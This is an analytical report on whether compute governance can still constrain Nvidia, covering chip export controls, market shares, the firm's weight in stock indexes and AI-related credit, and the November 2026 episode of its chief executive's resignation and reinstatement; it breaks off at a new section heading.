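# Can compute governance still constrain a systemically important chip firm?

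## How chips became a way to govern AI, and why one firm is at the centre

Compute governance is policy that acts on artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Nearly all of that power comes from AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, so the policies mostly concern who may buy the chips, where they are, and what their owners do with them. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of these chips, measured by computing power, so restrictions on AI chips mostly fall on Nvidia. In the three months to 25 October 2026 it took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres.

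The United States first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular Chinese companies. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to advanced AI chips in general. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, makes the general case for governing AI through chips.

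Compute governance has three kinds of instruments. Export controls forbid selling listed chips abroad, or to listed buyers, without a government licence. Chip tracking lets an authority check where a chip is after it is sold. Compute-based safety rules put extra legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation.

### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, is essentially an enormous set of numbers, and training or using one consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other's results, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time. Graphics chips already worked this way, and between about 2010 and 2012 researchers began to train neural networks on them. Nvidia's data-centre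 chips are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job.

Engineers rate a chip by how many operations it can perform each second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as its 2016 predecessor, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The largest projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, and Epoch AI found that chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies that break down their costs. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, and longer runs for about a third. A developer short of chips can therefore make up some of the difference by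 training for longer.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns finer than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. This process produces the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic.

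Each die needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly enough. This memory is expensive and comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC joins die and memory in a single package. The package goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server with ordinary processors and network links, and the server into a data centre with cooling and a power supply to match. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice what its chips do. The chips cost little to make compared with what they sell for. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components puts the total cost of dies, memory, packaging and assembly at about $53 billion across four designers in 2025.

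Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which in late 2025 was probably memory, so designers have to reserve capacity well ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make from its suppliers, have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. These commitments help Nvidia secure capacity, but they also mean that a sudden fall in its sales would spread to its suppliers.

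### Why governments can act through chips

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed. Sastry and colleagues drew on this contrast to identify four properties that make compute a practical place to intervene.

Compute is *detectable* because a large training run takes thousands of chips in one cluster, in a building that uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to conceal. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of these buildings. In *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Smaller runs are harder to detect, and Sastry and colleagues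 accept that small specialised models, in military use for example, could be dangerous without needing such a building.

Compute is also *excludable*, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Attempts to exclude buyers have had mixed results since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Refusing to sell to some buyers works only if someone checks what happens to the chips sold to others.

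Compute is also *quantifiable*. Chips of different speeds are usually counted in H100-equivalents. This count is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, divided by the H100's speed. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is a simplification because it ignores memory and the links between chips. In one year, Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the plain count of operations grew 2.6-fold.

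Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is true for anyone with access to the sales records. Outsiders have to estimate. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound of most estimates is about twice the lower bound, and the group trusts its Nvidia numbers most because Nvidia discloses the most. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million in March 2026, after using volumes that Amazon had disclosed. So a regulator who wants an accurate count needs the companies' cooperation or the legal power to demand their records.

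The fourth property is *concentration* of supply. One company makes the lithography machines, one does almost all the fabrication, three make the memory, and a handful design the chips. A rule that binds the companies at any one of these stages affects most of the AI industry.

Growth also makes controls on new chip sales more effective. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute in each quarter's new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate like that, chips sold in the last year make up about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and chips sold in the last two years about 84 per cent. A government that controls new sales therefore soon controls most existing compute. If it waits a year, the chips sold in the meantime will have more computing power than all the chips sold before them.

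The authors argued that these four properties let a government see who is building what, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce its rules. They sketched mechanisms ranging from mandatory reports by cloud providers to an international chip registry and hardware that would let a training run proceed only with several parties' consent. They recommended none of these outright and disagreed about which would be desirable at all. They also warned that better algorithms could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, that controls could push buyers to evade them or build a separate supply chain, and that control over compute could concentrate power in too few hands.

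### How much of the market Nvidia holds

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and, because its chips are faster than most, over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Its share of new chip sales was nearly the same. The quarterly figures below come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and the percentages are shares of the five companies' total.

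| Designer | Main AI chips | Compute sold, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Hopper GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Instinct | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These shares are less precise than their decimal places imply. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put Nvidia's share of total compute at "over 60%", and part of the difference between that and 66 per cent may come from the cut to Amazon's numbers.

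Google has gained ground since. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the compute it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. That is twice Google's figure in the table, but the whole market was growing too. If total sales followed the 2.5-fold trend, they would have risen from 4.5 million in late 2025 to roughly 8 million by mid-2026. Google would then have about a quarter of them, a gain of a few points in half a year by this rough calculation. Google may gain more. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reported in October that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will offer them in its cloud, and that Anthropic has about $400 billion of commitments tied to them. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI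 Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, doubted that AMD, the other big seller to outside customers, was taking any of Nvidia's share in AI systems.

Nvidia's lead is wider in revenue than in compute. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter that most nearly matches Nvidia's latest, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about five times that. In compute, the ratio of Nvidia to Google was about three to one at the end of 2025. Much of the gap comes from price. Nvidia kept 74.8 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), while Google gets its TPUs at the price Broadcom charges and adds no retail margin when it uses them itself.

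The buyers are concentrated as well. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres), owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held the most, thanks to its own chips. All five are American, and about 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The US government could therefore monitor most of the world's compute through its owners, without regulating Nvidia. But it would miss the fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business, sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, which nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, against $60.1 billion from the hyperscale group.

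China, the main target of the export controls, is the exception to all of this. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market. Figures from the market researcher IDC, reported second-hand in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), put Nvidia at 34 per cent of data-centre AI chips there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28 per cent. Huawei makes its chips through its own supply chain because US controls cut it off from TSMC. This is the decoupling that Sastry and colleagues warned of, but it is far from complete. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, even in China, and Huawei's chips are weaker and fewer.

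### One firm to regulate, and that firm's weight

This market is convenient for a regulator. Thousands of organisations in many countries develop AI, and most of them need chips from Nvidia, a California company whose accounts are subject to American law. Nvidia knows its direct customers and decides what goes into its next design, including any feature that would report a chip's location. ASML and TSMC are narrower points in the supply chain because they have fewer rivals, but both are based outside the United States, and Nvidia sells the finished product.

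The same concentration that makes compute governance feasible also gives Nvidia influence over the rules. A rule that reduces its sales also costs its suppliers, who are counting on that $390 billion, and its shareholders, who now include most people with an index fund. Officials will take those losses into account whether or not the company lobbies. They also depend on Nvidia for much of their information, because the firm has the best figures on where chips go and the best idea of how a new requirement would affect a chip's design.

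How much an export restriction costs Nvidia depends a good deal on demand. The company forecast $130 billion of revenue for its next quarter while assuming it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China. While AI companies want more chips than they can get, Nvidia can usually sell a chip barred from one country to a buyer in another, so a restriction costs it little in the short run, though it may weaken its long-term position in China. In a slump, Nvidia would lose the sale, and governments would have to decide whether to keep enforcing the restriction while the firm's troubles were already spreading to the rest of the economy.

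## How the firm's size reaches the stock market, credit and growth

A rule that hurts Nvidia could also hurt the wider economy through share indexes, household spending, investment and credit. Index funds hold Nvidia's shares, so a fall in the share price reduces the savings of millions of households, which then spend less. Its chips are a large part of the cost of an investment boom that adds to economic growth. Lenders also accept the chips as security for loans, some of which chip designers back. These four channels differ a good deal in strength, and few rules would act through all of them.

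### Share indexes

The S&P 500 follows about 500 large American companies and weights each one by its market capitalisation, the value of all its shares at the current price. That makes one company's effect on the index easy to calculate:

*contribution to the index's move = the company's weight at the start × the company's return*

Nvidia's shares fell 8 per cent on 4 December 2026, after a report that the company would file its quarterly accounts late. Its weight in the index was 5.7 per cent, second only to Apple's, according to CFi.CN's *英伟达重挫25%仍绑指数基金 每千元含57元风险几何* (2026), a Chinese market report. Nvidia's fall therefore directly took about 0.46 percentage points off the index (8 per cent of 5.7), a little under a third of the 1.47 per cent drop reported in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Other AI shares fell too, on doubts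 about OpenAI's revenue targets.

The formula can also be used to work out a company's weight in the index. Der Stieg (2026), in *Beneath the Index*, a newsletter that divides each week's move among the companies, calculated that Nvidia's 19.88 per cent gain in Thanksgiving week added 83.13 points to the index. The index rose 387.10 points that week from 6,910.39, so Nvidia, one of 500 companies, supplied more than a fifth of the gain. Its contribution was 1.2 per cent of the starting level, and dividing that by its return gives a weight of about 6 per cent.

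A company's weight in the index shrinks as its share price falls. In early October Nvidia made up 8.6 per cent of the index, and the same 8 per cent fall would have lowered the index by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.46. The index is therefore most exposed to Nvidia at the top of a boom and less exposed after a long slide.

For the same reason, Nvidia's share of the index's long rise depends heavily on the end date. Nvidia made up about 1.1 per cent of the index at the end of 2022, and by 6 October 2026 its share price was roughly sixteen times higher than it had been then. By the formula, Nvidia contributed about 17 of the index's 104 percentage points of gain, or a sixth. With an end date two months later, the same calculation gives about a tenth. Its share of the growth in profits is probably larger. Nvidia's annual net income rose from about $4 billion to about $120 billion between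 its 2023 and 2026 financial years, which on a rough count is a fifth or more of the growth in the index companies' combined profits. The rise in its share price therefore reflects earnings as well as enthusiasm, though those earnings will last only as long as its customers keep spending.

*Ohne Nvidia kein Bullenmarkt?* (2026), a German summary of an analyst's note, goes much further, relaying the argument that the whole American bull market depends on this one share. The market in 2026 gave this argument little support. By early December Nvidia was down about 25 per cent since January, but the S&P 500 was up about 7 per cent because Micron, AMD, Intel and others had risen. *Glad I've been diversified* (Ro, 2026) points to an even sharper contrast in the week Nvidia's chief executive resigned, when Nvidia lost 12.7 per cent and the index gained 2.5 per cent. Nvidia made up around 7 per cent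 of the index, so its fall must have taken off about 0.9 percentage points, and the other companies must have added about 3.4. However, a much wider sell-off followed the next week.

The fall of 27 January 2025 is an earlier test. A week before, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model that performed close to the best American ones and, by the company's account, had cost far less to train. Investors took this as a sign that AI companies might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Nvidia fell 17 per cent in a day and lost about $590 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. The S&P 500 fell 1.46 per cent. Nvidia's weight in the index was then just under 7 per cent, so the formula attributes about 1.1 percentage points of that fall, or nearly four-fifths, to Nvidia. Broadcom, which makes Google's chips, also fell 17 per cent, and shares fell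 in power companies that had hoped to supply data centres. But the Dow Jones index of thirty established companies, in which Nvidia has a small weight, rose. Nvidia won back 9 per cent the next day, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced bigger spending plans for the year.

Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025 because investors expected demand for its chips to weaken. Orders held, so the fall had little effect outside the stock market. It also came before AI companies had done most of their borrowing, so it is weak evidence of how lenders would react today.

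These episodes suggest that a regulator should ask whether bad news for Nvidia is also bad news for AI spending. A ban on selling a certain chip to China is mostly bad news for Nvidia alone, since American data centres still get built. Nvidia may also be able to sell the barred chips elsewhere. A rule that made American companies train fewer large models would reduce AI spending too, and it would hit Nvidia, Broadcom, the hyperscalers and the power companies on the same day. The formula counts only Nvidia's own contribution, but the seven largest technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, and their shares can fall together.

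### Household wealth and spending

Share prices affect the economy mainly because people who feel richer spend more. About 73 million American households own mutual funds, and half of those hold an S&P 500 fund, according to CFi.CN. Someone with $1,000 in such a fund has about $57 in Nvidia. Many people have more in Nvidia than they think, and *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* (Mauck, 2026) describes how one fall in its share price could hit a retirement account through three different funds at once.

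Stock wealth is spread much less evenly than fund ownership. The richest tenth of American families own roughly 85 per cent of it, according to the Associated Press article *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). The article also reported that the rise in AI shares had lifted consumer spending enough to speed up economic growth, and that some economists feared a slowdown if the market kept falling.

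By a common estimate, American households raise or cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of stock wealth they gain or lose. Ro put Nvidia's value at $3.9 trillion in mid-November, 31.9 per cent below its peak on 6 October, a loss of about $1.8 trillion. At three cents per dollar, that would cut spending by $54 billion a year, or less than 0.2 per cent of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion. That overstates the effect, because foreigners own part of the company.

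The effect on spending would be larger if the rest of the market fell too. The S&P 500 companies are together worth roughly $60 trillion. A 20 per cent fall would wipe out $12 trillion, and at the same three cents per dollar, households would cut spending by $360 billion a year, more than 1 per cent of the economy. A fall in Nvidia's shares alone would be too small to cause a recession through household spending, but a general fall in AI shares that started with Nvidia could contribute to one.

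Most of the effect of share prices on spending comes from a few million rich families. But tens of millions of people own a little Nvidia through their pensions and can see on the news when the index falls. Officials who worry about voters may therefore react to a fall too small to affect growth.

### Investment

The biggest technology firms spent roughly $800 billion in 2026 on data centres and the chips and other equipment inside them, or about 2.5 per cent of American GDP, according to Madhani and Rugaber. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia University projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of GDP over those years. That averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year, so the projection holds only if spending rises well above its 2026 level.

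*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a draft from March, starts from the point that AI is a very physical business, though people usually call it intangible, because it needs buildings, power lines, cooling and chips. Columbia Business School quoted Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers".

The boom adds less to American GDP than $800 billion of spending suggests, because much of the equipment, especially the chips, comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces. If an American company pays $1 million for servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, imports rise by about as much, and GDP hardly changes. Van Nieuwerburgh's remark is easier to defend if one counts the spending before subtracting imports, but the figure after subtraction shows how much American output depends on the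 boom.

Imports would also soften the effect of a slump on American GDP. If the technology firms cut their spending by a quarter, or $200 billion, the cut would equal about 0.6 per cent of GDP. The fall in GDP would be smaller, because TSMC in Taiwan and the South Korean memory makers would lose a large part of the orders. Lower interest rates might offset some of the rest. The Bank of England said in its November report that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world, so a slump in that demand should make borrowing cheaper for everyone else.

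Investment adds to GDP growth only when it is rising, however high it already is. If data-centre spending stayed at $800 billion next year, suppliers would lose no orders, but the spending's contribution to growth would fall to about zero. A government that relies on the boom for its growth figures would notice that well before any company was in trouble.

Export controls do little harm through this channel because they don't restrict construction at home. If anything, they leave more chips for American buyers. A limit on how much computation a developer may use, or a slow licensing process for large data centres, would affect that construction directly.

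### Credit

Debt is the newest of the four channels and the hardest to measure. The large cloud companies paid for their first AI data centres mostly out of their own cash flow. Since then they have been turning to landlords, bond investors, private credit funds (non-bank funds that lend directly to companies) and companies set up to own a single project, according to Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

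In its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, the Federal Reserve found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Such debt has grown from less than 6 per cent of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2023 to about 31 per cent now. More than $1.1 trillion of the public debt is still outstanding, not counting private loans.

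Chips serve as collateral for loans, meaning the lender can seize them if the borrower doesn't pay. A small cloud company that wants $100 million of Nvidia chips might borrow $70 million and pledge the chips themselves. This is risky for the lender because AI chips age fast. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a digest of other organisations' reports, puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, and a new generation of chips can cut the price of the old one much sooner. If the borrower fails in year three, the lender may be left with chips it can't sell.

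So makers of graphics processors often guarantee what the pledged chips will be worth later, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Federal Reserve report. In the example above, Nvidia might promise that the chips will fetch at least $30 million after three years. If they fetch only $12 million, Nvidia pays the other $18 million. The lender can then offer a larger or cheaper loan, the cloud company can buy more chips, and Nvidia makes a sale it might not have made otherwise.

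But used chips are cheap when demand for computing is weak, which is also when Nvidia sells fewer new ones. It would have to pay on many guarantees while its revenue was falling. This is why the Fed concluded that such companies' exposure to a downturn may be much higher than the liabilities on their balance sheets.

Chip designers also buy shares in their customers. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted Nvidia's stakes in the cloud company CoreWeave and in OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which spends the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue and keeps the shares. Since it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, the shares effectively cost it about $250 million. This is a good deal for Nvidia if the cloud company succeeds, but an investor who looks only at the revenue can't tell how much of the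 demand would exist without Nvidia's money.

The ECB's economists made the same point about such deals in general, writing that they "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The loop also affects profits, as Alphabet and Amazon report other income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is also their customer. These arrangements are usually called circular financing.

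The largest sums are in leases. A hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre that someone else will build and own, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't book the lease as a liability until the building is in use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana works roughly like this. Because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture, the debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58 per cent, a high return for that rating. Shaping Tomorrow adds that Meta guaranteed $28 billion of residual value, meaning it promised to cover the owners if the property is worth less than planned when the lease ends.

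Three central banks counted these promises in November 2026. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's count. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Leases not yet started, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
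| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | All off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | The hyperscalers | Debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together | Over $4 trillion |

The totals differ because the banks counted different companies and different promises. None of them is a forecast of losses. The Fed adds up the largest amounts companies might have to pay over many years, without discounting them to present value, and warns that the result isn't directly comparable with debt.

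An export rule can affect this market through the resale price of chips. If the rule reduces the number of countries where owners may sell used chips, the collateral is worth slightly less and the guarantees cost slightly more. This hardly matters while computing power is scarce, because there are plenty of domestic buyers. In a glut it could matter a lot, and lenders would then share Nvidia's interest in looser rules.

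### What the central banks make of it

The boom's reliance on borrowing is the main reason the ECB has become more worried about it over the past year. In November 2025 the bank's then vice-president, Luis de Guindos, said that an "accident" was possible but that companies' healthier finances set the boom apart from the dotcom bubble, as Channels TV reported. By November 2026 the ECB wrote that the "rapid shift towards debt finance" recalled both the dotcom and the subprime bubbles.

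The ECB judges in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in AI asset prices would do little direct damage to euro area banks, but could hurt them through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks. It also says that current share prices depend on very ambitious expectations of AI companies' earnings.

The largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds, utilities and related companies. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier layers of data-centre debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said these opaque arrangements can make a sell-off worse because investors find it "hard to know where risk resides". In September and October, the Fed asked 23 people at banks, brokers, funds and advisory firms what worried them, and 87 per cent named AI,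 up from 50 per cent in the May survey. The group was small and answered after a year of headlines about AI bubbles, but the jump is still striking.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes how the financial system behaved during the market's worst weeks, which had just ended. Companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week. Hedge funds made the fall steeper by reducing their borrowing, but other markets barely reacted and British financial firms coped. The Bank was concerned that in a larger shock, investors who lose money on shares might also have to sell government bonds. It expects AI companies to need still more outside money in 2027.

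The same report estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all investment-grade corporate issuance. The Fed's figure of 31 per cent is much higher because it covers all borrowing for advanced computing and leaves financial companies out of the comparison.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, put private credit worldwide at $1.5 to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Banks' direct exposure to it was around $220 billion, though commercial estimates ran as high as $500 billion. The International Monetary Fund raised the same concern about circular financing. Both assessments predate those of the three central banks, and the autumn's figures are worse.

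### Closer to 2000 than to 2008

Share prices crashed in both 2000 and 2008, with very different results. The Nasdaq composite lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the United States had an eight-month recession. The crisis of 2007 to 2009 brought an eighteen-month recession in which output fell by about 4 per cent.

The difference was largely debt. The loss on a share stops with its owner, but when a borrower can't repay, the lender loses money that it may itself have borrowed. A lender in that position sells other assets to pay its own creditors, which pushes down prices for everyone who holds the same assets. Banks that have lost capital also lend less, so even sound companies and home buyers can't borrow. In 2008, millions of households had mortgages they couldn't afford, and banks funded much of what they held with short-term money that lenders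 could withdraw overnight.

ECB economists identified several similarities with 2008. Obligations work like debt without appearing as debt, revenue returns to whoever funded it, credit ratings may be too generous, some loans outlast the equipment they paid for, and borrowing has built up outside the banks. Lichtenberg added a comparison with December 2007, when Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles it had created. The hyperscalers could go through something similar if earnings disappoint, though more slowly, since the ECB expects the debt to appear on their balance sheets gradually.

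However, American household debt is below its long-run median relative to GDP, and banks report capital close to historical highs, according to 樊. The ECB compared private credit in the United States with subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 crisis. Subprime mortgages came to 10.9 per cent of GDP in 2006, and private credit is about half of that, as Ara reported. Private credit funds borrow little, and most of their money is long-term, so they can't face a run as the banks did.

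That comparison covers only private credit, and it makes the present look safer than it is. The $3 trillion of promises that the Fed counted is about 9 per cent of American GDP, and the ECB's $4 trillion is about 12 per cent, which is in the same range as subprime. But most of these promises come from some of the most profitable companies in the world, and Microsoft is much more likely to repay than a family whose mortgage payment has just doubled. Hedge funds are a weaker point. 樊 notes that their borrowing is at its highest since the data began in 2013, and in November they sold as prices fell.

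On balance the boom looks more like 2000 than 2008, and most like the telecoms part of the 2000 boom. In the late 1990s telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent their customers money to buy their equipment. When demand disappointed, the customers failed, and the equipment makers lost both their sales and their loans. The damage was severe for the industry and its lenders, and moderate for everyone else. The Fed expects the pace of investment in the present cycle to overtake that of the 1990s telecoms boom soon. The boom could come to look more like 2008 if debt keeps growing at its recent rate, since each year of borrowing shifts more of any loss from shareholders to lenders.

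In this comparison Nvidia is in Lucent's position, but with far more cash and much higher margins. A sudden loss of sales would hurt it through both its revenue and its customers' debts. It is hard to say now how much it could lose on those debts. According to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026), Nvidia confirmed on 4 December that it would file its quarterly report late because of "material weaknesses" in its controls. Until it files, officials will have to rely on July figures for how much of its customers' borrowing it has guaranteed.

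## What happened when Nvidia lost its chief executive in November 2026

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and had run it since its founding, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. In the week of 16 to 20 November, Nvidia lost about $900 billion of market value, the most any company has lost in one week, and the S&P 500 fell 8.6 per cent. President Donald Trump pressed the board to take Huang back, and it reinstated him on 23 November. The episode shows how one government responded when Nvidia's shares were falling fast and the government had an easy way to act. It did not test how a government treats a rule that hurts Nvidia, because no regulator had forced Huang out.

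### Eleven days without Huang

Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief executive.

The board at first turned down Huang's offer to return, according to the Associated Press's *Stocks soar, Trump thrilled* (2026), and insisted publicly that it wasn't considering the idea. Trump had started lobbying for Huang almost as soon as the resignation became known. Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped, and Vance became more involved over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, as Madhani and Rugaber reported. Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia only the week before.

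On Monday 23 November the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the US government had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to ABC News' *Some Republicans condemn Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia after Trump steps in* (2026). The board had not finished its own inquiry into whether a foreign spy had targeted Huang, so on that question the directors relied on the word of an administration that was also asking them to bring him back.

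The table compares Nvidia's share price with the index over these weeks. Nvidia's moves in the first and last rows are calculated from its fall since the October peak and its gain over the full Thanksgiving week.

| Period (2026) | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October to 6 November | −22% | about −5.5% | Sell-off in AI shares; midterm elections |
| 9 to 13 November | −12.7% | +2.5% | Huang resigns |
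| 16 to 20 November | −23% | −8.6% | Board refuses to take Huang back; report of SEC scrutiny |
| 23 November | +31.5% | +4.7% | Huang returns |
| 24 to 27 November | −9% | +0.8% | AI shares slip again |

### How much of the fall was Nvidia's own

The S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67 on 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), and at 6,910.39 a week later. Nvidia was worth about $3.9 trillion at the start of that week and the index companies together roughly $60 trillion, so its weight was about 6.5 per cent. Its own contribution was therefore:

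*6.5% × 23% = 1.5 percentage points*

Nvidia accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of the index's 8.6-point fall, or a little over a sixth. This assumes Nvidia had a weight of 6.5 per cent, which is an estimate, but using 6 or 7 per cent changes its contribution by only about a tenth of a point. The other companies accounted for the remaining 7.1 points. They made up 93.5 per cent of the index, so their shares fell by about 7.6 per cent on average (7.1 ÷ 0.935). Without Nvidia, the index would still have had its worst week since April 2025.

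Nvidia accounted for a larger share of the rebound than of the fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) reported that the index gained 326.78 points, or 4.73 per cent, on 23 November. Nvidia's weight had fallen to about 5.5 per cent by then, and its 31.5 per cent jump added about 1.7 percentage points, more than a third of the gain. By that evening Nvidia stood about 1 per cent above its price of 13 November (0.77 × 1.315 = 1.01), while the index had recovered just over half of its loss, according to the Associated Press's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). If Huang's absence had been the market's main problem, the rest of the index should have recovered more.

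Some of Monday's rise would probably have happened anyway. Before Nvidia's announcement, futures, which are contracts on the index's later value, pointed to a gain of more than 2 per cent at the opening, according to an earlier Associated Press report. That leaves less than 2.7 percentage points for the news, and Nvidia's own jump could account for more than half of that. This split is approximate, because Trump had been publicly urging Huang to return and some traders may already have been betting on it.

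Comparing Nvidia with the rest of the index gives a rough idea of what Huang was worth to investors. In the week he resigned, Nvidia fell 12.7 per cent while the other companies rose by almost 4, a gap of about 16 points. In Thanksgiving week Nvidia rose 19.9 per cent and the others just under 5, a gap of 15 points the other way. Investors seem to have valued having Huang in charge at around 15 per cent of the company, or $600 billion, which is about one point on the index. Other news about Nvidia came out in both weeks, so this estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. The second gap may also reflect more than Huang's talent, because investors had just learned that the president would step in on Nvidia's behalf, and that is worth money to shareholders whoever runs the company.

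### The other causes

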